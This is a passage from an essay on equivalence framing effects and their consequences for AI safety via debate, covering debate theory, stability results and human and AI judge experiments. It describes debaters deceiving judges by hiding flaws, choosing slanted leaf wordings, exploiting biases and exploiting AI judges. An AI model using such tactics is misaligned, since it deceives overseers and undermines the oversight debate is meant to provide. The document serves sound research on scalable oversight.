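The gap was 49 points among first answers and 8 among second answers. If students had responded only to the version in front of them, the second gap would have been about as large as the first. If they had repeated their first answer, it would have been just as large in the opposite direction. The result is close to midway between these two outcomes, as in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment. With about 45 students in each order, the 8-point gap could easily be due to chance.

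These results support Druckman's finding that exposure to both wordings removes most of the average difference. But the students had already answered one version when they responded to the second, and some may have repeated their answer just to be consistent. Someone who hears two opposing speakers and decides only at the end has no earlier answer to repeat.

People can also answer consistently and still be influenced by framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir used the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire, to measure how much students enjoy effortful thinking. Of the students in the upper half, 79% gave the same answer to both versions of the disease problem, compared with 65% in the lower half. Yet the wording affected both groups' first answers equally, so the upper half were only better at sticking to an answer that the wording had already influenced. This advantage may depend on remembering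 the first version, since Levin and colleagues found no relation between the scale and consistency when the versions were a week apart.

### Noticing that the wording matters

Listeners could supply a counter-frame themselves by working out that "200 of 600 saved" means 400 deaths and asking whether they would still make the same choice. LeBoeuf and Shafir's other experiment suggests that they rarely do, even when they have to explain their decision.

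In that experiment, 365 students answered up to seven framing problems, each in one wording only, and a randomly chosen half had to give a brief reason for every choice. All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble under the gain wording and 68% under the loss wording. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 statistical tests of whether the effects or their interactions depended on giving reasons or on how much students enjoyed thinking. Only one was significant. In the choice between surgery and radiation, giving reasons increased the effect of the wording instead of reducing it. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 28 tests.

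Some earlier studies found that asking for reasons reduces framing. In one, by Sieck and Yates, participants had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing, but an 18-point gap remained in the disease problem. So requiring listeners to write down reasons is unlikely to make them restate a speaker's wording in the opposite frame. People can give good reasons for a choice without noticing that another description would have suggested different ones.

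People who see both versions may not notice the change of wording. Lambdin and Shaffer showed both versions of the disease problem to 72 other students and asked them to guess what the researchers were testing. The researchers accepted any answer that mentioned a change of wording, but only 32% of the students gave one (95% CI 21% to 43%). Others thought the study was about the value of human life or willingness to take risks. One student who guessed wrong was very confident in his answer and rated the experiment completely transparent.

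This test is somewhat harder than recognizing that two descriptions are equivalent, since a student could see that the programmes were the same and still guess wrongly about the purpose. But a choice between lotteries in the same study suggests that many students do miss the equivalence. The better lottery paid at least as much as the other for every colour of marble. One version listed each colour separately, which made this easy to see, and 96% of the 89 students chose the better lottery. The other version combined colours with the same payoff, and only 33% chose the better lottery. It now appeared to have one way to win and two ways to lose, while the worse lottery appeared to have two ways to win and one way to lose.

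Students who had already seen the clear version did no better on the confusing one. According to the published counts, 12 of these 45 students (27%) chose the better lottery, compared with 17 of the 44 (39%) who saw the confusing version first. The difference could easily be chance. Of the 72 students who guessed at the purpose of the disease problem, only 3% correctly identified the purpose of the lottery problem.

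An opponent can tell the listener that two descriptions are the same and show the arithmetic, which these experiments did not do. This should work better than leaving people to discover the connection, but the opponent must notice that the wording is influencing the listener and decide that correcting it is worth the time. Unlike members of a like-minded group, opponents have a motive to look for such an advantage. Some wordings are harder to counter than others. Replying to "200 will be saved" takes one subtraction, while replying to the confusing lottery requires separating the colours again and comparing the payoffs.

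People who understand that two descriptions are equivalent may still not settle on a preference. LeBoeuf and Shafir say that people who know both wordings are drawn back and forth between the choices each one suggests. They compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers can see in two orientations but not both at once. A framing effect of about 10 points remains even when a single problem describes each option fully.

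### When one wording has more influence

In a real exchange, people hear one wording after the other. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, studied whether the second can undo the effect of the first. They built on experiments by Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2014). In one, people read about programmes to deal with a threat to 600 lives, described first by lives lost and then by lives saved, or in the opposite order. Attitudes changed less when the wording went from negative to positive than from positive to negative. People also took longer to convert negative descriptions into positive ones than the reverse.

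This asymmetry would give negative wording an advantage whether it comes first or second. A positive reply changes the attitudes formed by negative wording only a little, while a negative reply has a larger effect on those formed by positive wording. People in both orders could therefore end up with similar attitudes, closer to those of people who read only the negative version than to those of people who read only the positive one. A comparison of the two orders would then show little or no framing effect, even though the negative wording had more influence.

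Lambdin and Shaffer's counts show a similar asymmetry in choices. The share choosing the sure option fell by 36 percentage points when the mortality version came second and rose by 21 when the survival version came second. The sample is too small to establish that the two changes differ in size, and the study was not designed to compare them.

Sparks and Ledgerwood then tested whether negative wording also prevails when people stand to gain something. They give the example of a shop that charges customers 10 cents if they forget to bring a bag, but could instead offer a 10-cent discount to those who bring one. A speaker can describe the possible loss by the chance of paying the charge or of avoiding it, and the possible gain by the chance of getting the discount or of missing it.

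Across five studies, negative wording always had the more lasting influence for possible losses. For possible gains, positive wording had the more lasting influence only if the situation was unfamiliar. Sparks and Ledgerwood suggest that both tendencies are useful, since attention to threats keeps people safe and attention to possible rewards encourages them to explore new surroundings.

The original asymmetry has been replicated several times, but the replications that Sparks and Ledgerwood cite are by themselves and Boydstun. Independent tests would strengthen the evidence, especially tests in which people hear both wordings before giving any answer. If the pattern holds in those tests, a speaker who warns about deaths would keep some advantage even after an opponent restates the same figures as lives saved. In a dispute over an unfamiliar benefit, the speaker who describes the chance of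 getting it would have the advantage.

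## What debate theory assumes about human judges

Some people in Druckman's experiments read both wordings before they answered, but the human judge in the mathematical theory of AI debate usually reads much less. Two AI systems break a large question into smaller ones, and the judge answers only the small question on which the debate ends. The theorems give conditions under which such a judge can settle questions far too large for any person to check. They rest on assumptions about how the judge answers, and framing effects cast doubt on some of those assumptions.

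### From a large claim to a leaf question

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a counting problem. Alice, one of two debaters, states how many prime numbers there are below some large number x and how many there are below x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in two, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge checks whether it is prime. A dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, takes about 100 steps.

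The same procedure works for claims in ordinary language. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coder that writes a large change to a program and an AI reviewer that checks it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces through the calculation, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. When the coder cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. The judge only has to look up which version the program uses.

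This last question, which the human judge answers directly, is called a leaf question. The name comes from picturing the ways of dividing the original claim as a tree whose branches end in small questions. A debate follows only one path through the tree, which saves a lot of human effort. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a model that drafts long legal contracts and prove that, under their assumptions, the number of human judgments needed to check a contract does not grow with its length. The verdict then depends on very few human answers, so each one matters a lot.

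### The judge as an oracle

The theory represents the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in a single step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, write it as

O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}

The input is the text of a question, encoded as a string of n zeros and ones. The output is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Two equivalent wordings are different inputs to O, and debate theory has no axiom of description invariance that would require O to give them the same output. Let u be the question "Is an operation that 90 of 100 patients survive safe enough to offer?" and u′ the question "Is an operation from which 10 of 100 patients die safe enough to offer?" A function can assign any output to any input, so the theory allows O(u) = 1 and O(u′) = 0.

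Equivalent questions have the same correct answer, so the two answers are guaranteed to agree only if both are correct. The theory assumes they are, partly by definition. In Li and colleagues' model, the true answer to a leaf question is whatever the oracle returns. In the contract example, correctness is "defined by human judgement". Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate generally treat human judgments this way. Under these definitions, a judge who approves the operation under u and rejects it under u′ has made no mistake. The theorems still hold, but they guarantee agreement with the judge's answers, including any effect the wording had on them.

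Allowing the judge's answers to be random does not solve the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as an independent random variable in one version of their model. This can represent a judge who says yes 60% of the time, but the probability of a yes can still differ between u and u′.

In the two most recent protocols, Alice divides each claim into sub-claims, so she chooses the wording of the leaf question. Bob can estimate how likely the sub-claims are or select one for further debate, but he cannot restate a sub-claim in the opposite wording. As written, these protocols therefore lack the counter-frame that removed most of the framing effect in Druckman's experiments, although a designer could add it.

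Alice may also know which wording will favor her. The theory gives both debaters access to the oracle, on the grounds that AI systems have learned a lot about human judgment and can predict what a person would say. An honest debater needs this ability to know which arguments people will accept, but it would also let a debater test several wordings in advance and use the one that gets the answer it wants.

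Inconsistent answers could easily go unnoticed, because the judge sees only one leaf. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a related danger. A debater might define the same term differently in different sub-claims, making an invalid argument look valid, and judges who see only the leaves might not catch it. The same could happen if one branch described a risk in terms of survivors and another in terms of deaths.

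Zhang and colleagues include human error in their model of one person questioning one AI system. They separate the rate at which a check would pass a false claim from the rate at which the person carries out the check incorrectly. A framing effect would count towards the second rate. But their theorems take both rates as given, and their simulations used a language model in place of the person, so the human error rate remains to be measured.

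### Stability

Splitting a claim into parts creates a problem even when the judge is perfect. Suppose x is the product of two huge prime numbers, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x is not prime, so her opponent, Bob, knows that at least one of her statements is false. To identify a false one, he would have to find a factor of x, and no known method does this in a reasonable time. A debater can therefore hide a flaw where neither side can find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

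Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether she thinks his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a leaf question, where the judge's answer shows who was closer. Alice earns a reward only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she cannot find it herself, Bob can lower his probability slightly for every sub-claim, which leaves her little error to point out.

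However, Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by assigning slightly low probabilities to many true sub-claims. The protocol therefore needs stability, the condition that small errors in the answers to sub-questions do not change the answer to the main question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as follows. Suppose each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are related to each other,

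P(the main answer changes) ≤ ρε

When ρ is small, errors in the sub-answers have a limited effect on the main answer. If ρ is 4 and each sub-answer is wrong at most 5% of the time, the main answer is wrong at most 20% of the time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three people who co-wrote the current version found and corrected the error.

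An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones. The safety guarantee is relative to the oracle, though, so it does not protect against a judge whose answers are wrong.

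### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice divides a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random to debate further. When they reach a sub-claim that is not divided further, Alice wins if the judge's answer matches hers.

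Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, no more than 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about 1/4, of finding an error. Ten independent picks would find at least one error about 95% of the time.

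Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error among the 50 would overturn that majority. Bob has a 1/50 chance of finding the error if he checks one paper at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. The protocol lets him reject the argument as too sensitive, even if it is correct. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments should not fail when one of them changes.

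Fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory, measures how sensitive the main answer is to changes in the sub-answers. A set of sub-answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them changes the main answer. Each sub-answer i has a weight tᵢ of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets these conditions.

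When Alice claims 66 papers, reversing any 17 of them changes the result. Each of the 66 therefore gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give the value as 4, which is exact for very large numbers of papers. When she claims 50, reversing any one of them changes the result, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. An argument in which all 99 sub-claims must be true has a total of 99.

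The weights also tell Bob how to choose. He picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is false, her false sub-answers form a sensitive block and so have a combined weight of at least 1. If the total is no more than ρ, Bob has a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking one of them. Then Alice has to defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the chance of reaching a leaf where her answer is false is at least

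(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance that a single debate exposes a lie is 1/64, so about 190 debates would expose one with 95% probability. A full three-level tree with 99 sub-claims at every step has 970,299 leaves.

Li and colleagues prove that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. In this proof, they imagine a second judge who differs from the first on a set of questions chosen to make the difference as hard to detect as possible. They treat two wordings of the same question as separate questions, so the theorem does not use the fact that a sensible judge should answer both alike.

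Stability gives some protection against framing because its definition covers errors that all occur together, but this protection weakens quickly with depth. With ρ = 4, an error rate of ε at the leaves can grow to 4ε one level up, 16ε at the second level and 64ε at the third. With three levels, the guarantee is therefore meaningful only if the judge is wrong on fewer than about 1.6% of leaf questions. Real errors would usually grow less than in this worst case, but many of the framing effects in earlier sections are ten or more times the 1.6% threshold.

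Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar condition to do without the second debater. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Robustness lets a checker test a sample of the answers instead of all of them. They consider the condition reasonable because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. Like stability, robustness limits the harm from wrong answers without reducing their number.

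### Errors in unknown places

In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal and was then at the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggested a way to deal with judges who are systematically wrong. He assumed that people give wrong answers to at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may then choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of all questions as unreliable, and replace the judge's answers to those questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that still holds if the answers in any such set are wrong.

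This would cover framing effects if the affected questions were rare enough. For example, Bob could mark every question that describes a risk by the number of survivors, and Alice would have to make her case without relying on those questions.

But a share of questions is meaningful only once someone specifies which questions to count. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters put to them at the leaves, which could be very different. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and debaters learn to steer half of debates towards that 1%, about half of the leaf answers will be wrong. A debater who gains from a misleading wording has an incentive to do this. Developers can observe which questions their trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

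The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that experiments cannot verify ε, because many of the questions debate is meant to settle have no known answers to compare with people's judgments. Irving replied that more expensive judgments, such as those of larger and more expert teams with more time, could sometimes serve as a standard. He also suggested raising ε until the protocol stops being useful for some task, then lowering it slightly. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It shows how much error the task can tolerate, which may be less than the error people actually make.

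The expensive standard might not reveal framing errors either, since graduate training and extra time did not make philosophers less susceptible to the disease problem. Framing does, however, allow a partial test that needs no known answers. As with the moral dilemmas, conflicting answers to equivalent wordings cannot all be right. If a share p₁ say yes under one wording and p₂ under the other, then whichever answer is correct, the error rate averaged over the two wordings is at least

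|p₁ − p₂| / 2

The test can only show that ε is too low, because people who answer both wordings alike may still be wrong.

### Random errors and shared shifts

Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might argue that an AI system trained by debate is safe. One of their main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that actually arise. They expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that exploit human biases. They think getting good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

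An invented example shows how the two kinds of error differ. Suppose the truth of a claim depends on the majority of 99 leaf answers, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority is right about 98% of the time, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. If a slanted wording lowers each answer's chance of being right by ten percentage points, to 50%, the majority is also right only half the time. The table gives other cases.

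| Each answer is right | Majority of 99 is right | Majority of 999 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | More than 99.9% |
| 55% | 84% | More than 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

Asking more people therefore removes noise but not a shift that they all share. Once the wording has pushed each person's chance of answering correctly below 50%, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The answers in this example are still independent in the sense that one person's error does not affect another's, so a model of independent random answers allows this result.

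The 2023 model of random answers includes a safeguard called a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a shared shift in the answers can change the outcome. If every answer's probability shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final output must shift by at most a constant K times as much. For a majority vote over 99 answers, K is about 8. Near the 50% mark, a one-point shift in each answer's probability moves the result by about eight points, so the averaging that suppresses noise also makes the outcome sensitive to a shared shift.

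Irving and colleagues proposed a majority vote of several judges as a remedy for belief bias, the tendency to judge arguments by prior beliefs. A vote would help if the judges' beliefs differed, but much less if they all leaned the same way. Chen and colleagues also mention majority votes, along with rephrasing the question. Rephrasing is the more promising remedy for framing effects. Suppose one wording raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 70% and the opposite wording lowers it to 50%. If 50 people read the first wording and 49 read the second, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The shifts may not cancel so neatly in practice, and someone other than the debater would have to choose the wordings.

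Wording can also change what training rewards. In the earlier example of the claim about 99 papers, suppose a single judge is right about any one paper 60% of the time. If Alice is honest, she loses 40% of debates because the judge errs. If she lies, Bob picks a false paper a quarter of the time, so she loses 45% of debates (¼ × 60% + ¾ × 40%). Training on many debates could detect this five-point advantage for honesty.

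But suppose Alice can word the leaf question so that the judge is ten points more likely to agree with her, whether or not she is right. If she lies and slants the question this way, she loses 35% of debates, fewer than if she were honest and worded it neutrally. If she is honest and slants the question, she loses 30%. Honesty reduces her losses by five points, while slanting the question reduces them by ten. Training would therefore favour slanted wording more strongly than honesty.

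Experiments are needed to show whether real judges respond like this. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for experiments with human subjects on how small perturbations affect methods such as debate. It says that these methods depend on stability, which researchers may be unable to prove, and lists the experiments among questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work. Buhl and colleagues also leave the space for evidence of stability blank in their safety argument. Rewording a leaf question without changing its facts would be one of the smallest perturbations to test, and the correct answer would stay the same by construction.

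## What debate experiments show about judges and wording

In early debate experiments with human debaters, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. The AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020. A debater could leave a key term vague and settle on a meaning only after the opponent had attacked a different one. Barnes and Christiano added a form of cross-examination so that opponents could pin down the meaning earlier.

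Cross-examination can expose a debater who switches between two meanings of a word. It is less useful against equivalence framing, because a debater who has chosen one of two equivalent descriptions can answer every question truthfully.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

Later experiments mostly measured how often judges reach the right answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read and quote. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy (p = 0.04). When AI systems argued, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, partly because the systems quoted much less of the story. In a similar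 2024 experiment with AI debaters by Akbir Khan and co-authors, non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*.

Rahman and colleagues tested claims about COVID-19, on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 claims as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Debate gave mainstream judges a 15-point advantage over consultancy. For sceptics the advantage was about 5 points and not significant (p = 0.2). Mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate, in 9% of debates compared with 23% of consultancy sessions.

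One of the claims was that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols. The researchers could have tested equivalence framing with little extra work by asking half the judges whether surgical masks are *more* effective than cloth ones. They reported no such comparison.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. An arrow separates accuracy before the arguments from accuracy after them.

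| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The 16-point gain that Carro and colleagues found is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it partly reflects a low starting point. Judges who start below 50% accuracy would improve even if the debate only confused them into guessing at random. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

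Carro and colleagues also required each debater to argue consistently from one general position, to prevent debaters from exploiting ambiguity. They worried that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise defend the same view in different words. This would have spoiled their experiment, but a test of equivalence framing needs something very similar, because the two sides must describe the same facts differently.

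### Confirmation bias

A judge who suspects a slanted description might try to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how well people check the answers of an AI system that they know is usually right. They re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people without it. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's, a strategy that can improve accuracy without any real checking.

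In their preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half also read a one-turn debate, with an argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model (p = 0.003). Those who also read the debate were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

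In the main experiment, which involved no debate, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74% (p = 0.19). GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4 rose after the research even when GPT-4 was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. The guidance was also poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong,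 experts thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Recchia and colleagues did not compare equivalent wordings either, but their result suggests that judges may have difficulty guarding against framing by checking facts. A judge who searches more carefully might find evidence against a false answer, but not against a true statement in slanted wording. If a debater says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, a judge who looks up the figure will find that it is correct and may trust the debater more.

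### Debates that differ in style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, varied how debaters presented their arguments. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were plain. In the rest, one side used a style meant to exploit a human bias. That side kept returning to its first point, committed logical fallacies, used jargon or argued at greater length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

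Using a style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% CI 2.9 to 14.2). Framing experiments usually compare two opposite wordings, so the equivalent here is to compare debates where one side used a style with debates where the other side did. That difference is twice as large, at about 17 points, which is not far below the 20 to 30 points expected in the disease problem. But some styles changed more than the wording, such as the longer arguments, which included an extra reason.

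The jargon debates come closest to a test of equivalent wordings, because the debater only restated the same evidence in legal or technical language. Jargon moved verdicts by 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to 18, so the effect could be zero. None of the four styles had a significant effect on its own. Jargon also makes a speaker sound more expert, whereas gain and loss wording presents the same outcome as good or bad.

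Two features of the design probably made the styles more effective. The opponent's speeches stayed the same whichever style the other side used, so no opponent translated the jargon into plain English. Liu and colleagues also kept a debate only if the style had moved the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The result therefore estimates the effect of styles that had already worked on an AI judge, not of jargon or long arguments in general. This screening makes the experiment more relevant to debate training in one respect, because a debater trained to win might select its wording in much the same way.

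Judges may resist a style that they notice. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used the style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants (p = 0.014). However, participants were asked to identify the side after they gave their verdict, and people who have just rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased.

Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%). The truthful side always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty between the two pairs of stories. Liu and colleagues treat it as an effect of speaking order.

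None of these four recent studies reports a comparison of equivalent wordings. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no debate experiment with human judges that reports one, although the searches did not cover PubMed, news or online forums. Framing researchers have compared equivalent wordings, but not in experiments with AI debaters.

### AI judges and equivalent wordings

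Training debaters requires many verdicts, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which this kind of training improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not significant.

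Researchers have tested equivalent wordings on AI models much more directly than on human judges of debates. In the largest recent test, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, in which someone asks whether to take a risky step. Each scenario gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of not succeeding, at four levels of probability. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

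A model has no memory of the other version of a question unless the researcher includes it in the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues could ask the same model both versions and count the changed answers directly. Across all models, 32.4% of answers changed with the wording.

| Model | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
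| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

The changes mostly followed the direction seen in people. At least 92% of them went from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" when the wording changed from success to failure. Only 0.6% of all pairs switched between "yes" and "no". A debate judge cannot answer "uncertain", so these figures don't show how often the wording would reverse a verdict. Random variation does not explain the changes, because answers differed more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

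The wording also changed the models' risk ratings for each step, by 0.54 points on a 5-point scale when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. In the disease problem, by contrast, framing affects people most at moderate probabilities, though the tasks are too different to compare closely. Three people read 140 pairs of the models' answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and they also thought the answers to the failure wording presented more risk. The wording of a question can therefore slant the advice given to someone who never saw the question.

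In a smaller test with three of the models, putting the probability into one standard form reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. A debate designer could easily do this for simple percentages. It makes answers more consistent, but the standard form can still bias them. If the designer converts every survival rate into a death rate, the judge will treat all operations alike but may still be too harsh on all of them. *Framing Matters* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing remedies treat surface symptoms rather than the causes inside the model.

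The instructions given to an AI judge, like the question, can affect its choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared pairs of answers under two sets of instructions with the same basic meaning. GPT-4o-mini's usual preference was the same under both sets for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same for 7 of 10. Ten questions is a very small sample, and the second set also added step-by-step directions, so the sets differed in more than wording.

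Tests with famous problems are harder to interpret because the problems appear in models' training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings when the prompt did not name the framing effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99% of the time under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording. The gap was larger in invented scenarios, so the model was not just repeating a textbook percentage. It may have learned what the effect should look like and produced it, or detected that it was being tested.

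### How a model could inherit human framing effects

Few studies give people and models the same framed text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), people and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rated a medicine on a 7-point scale. People's ratings averaged 5.2 after a positive description and 4.6 after a negative one, while ChatGPT gave 5 and 4 in every trial. The paper suggests that part of the human effect comes from associations between words. A model could learn these from text alone, before any training to judge.

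Training a model to predict human verdicts also rewards it for copying framing effects. Suppose 63% of people approve a proposal under one wording and 37% under an equivalent one, and both wordings are equally common in the training data. A model that always gives the same answer will agree with a randomly chosen person 50% of the time. A model that approves under the first wording and rejects under the second will agree 63% of the time. Developers who choose the model that best matches human verdicts will therefore choose the one with the framing effect.

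The same thing happens if the model predicts probabilities. A common training method penalizes it by −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the verdict the person reached. The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.659, when the model predicts 63% approval for one wording and 37% for the other. Predicting 50% for both gives an average penalty of about 0.693. More human verdicts would only help the model copy the effect more exactly.

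An AI judge could enlarge the effect. If it always gives the more likely verdict, it will approve every time under the first wording and reject every time under the second, turning a 26-point gap among people into a 100-point gap in the training signal. The debaters would then have a much stronger incentive to learn the winning wording than if individual people judged them.

It is uncertain whether real AI judges copy people this closely. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge in 68% of debates. Each was right about 70% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 58% of debates if their errors had been unrelated. The extra agreement could come from shared biases or from some claims being easier for everyone.

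A model that imitates people may also add framing effects that they don't have. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes a study in which people read statements worded for or against a proposal. The two wordings may not have been strictly equivalent. The wording affected people's initial opinions on two topics, but not how much they later changed their minds on any topic. When language models simulated the same people, the wording did affect how much the simulated people changed their minds about universal basic income (Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6) and weight-loss drugs (Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3).

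Developers could collect human verdicts on both wordings of each question and train the model to predict their average. In the example above, it would learn to predict 50% approval under either wording. Debaters would then gain nothing by switching wordings, but the average would still be wrong if one wording had misled people more than the other.
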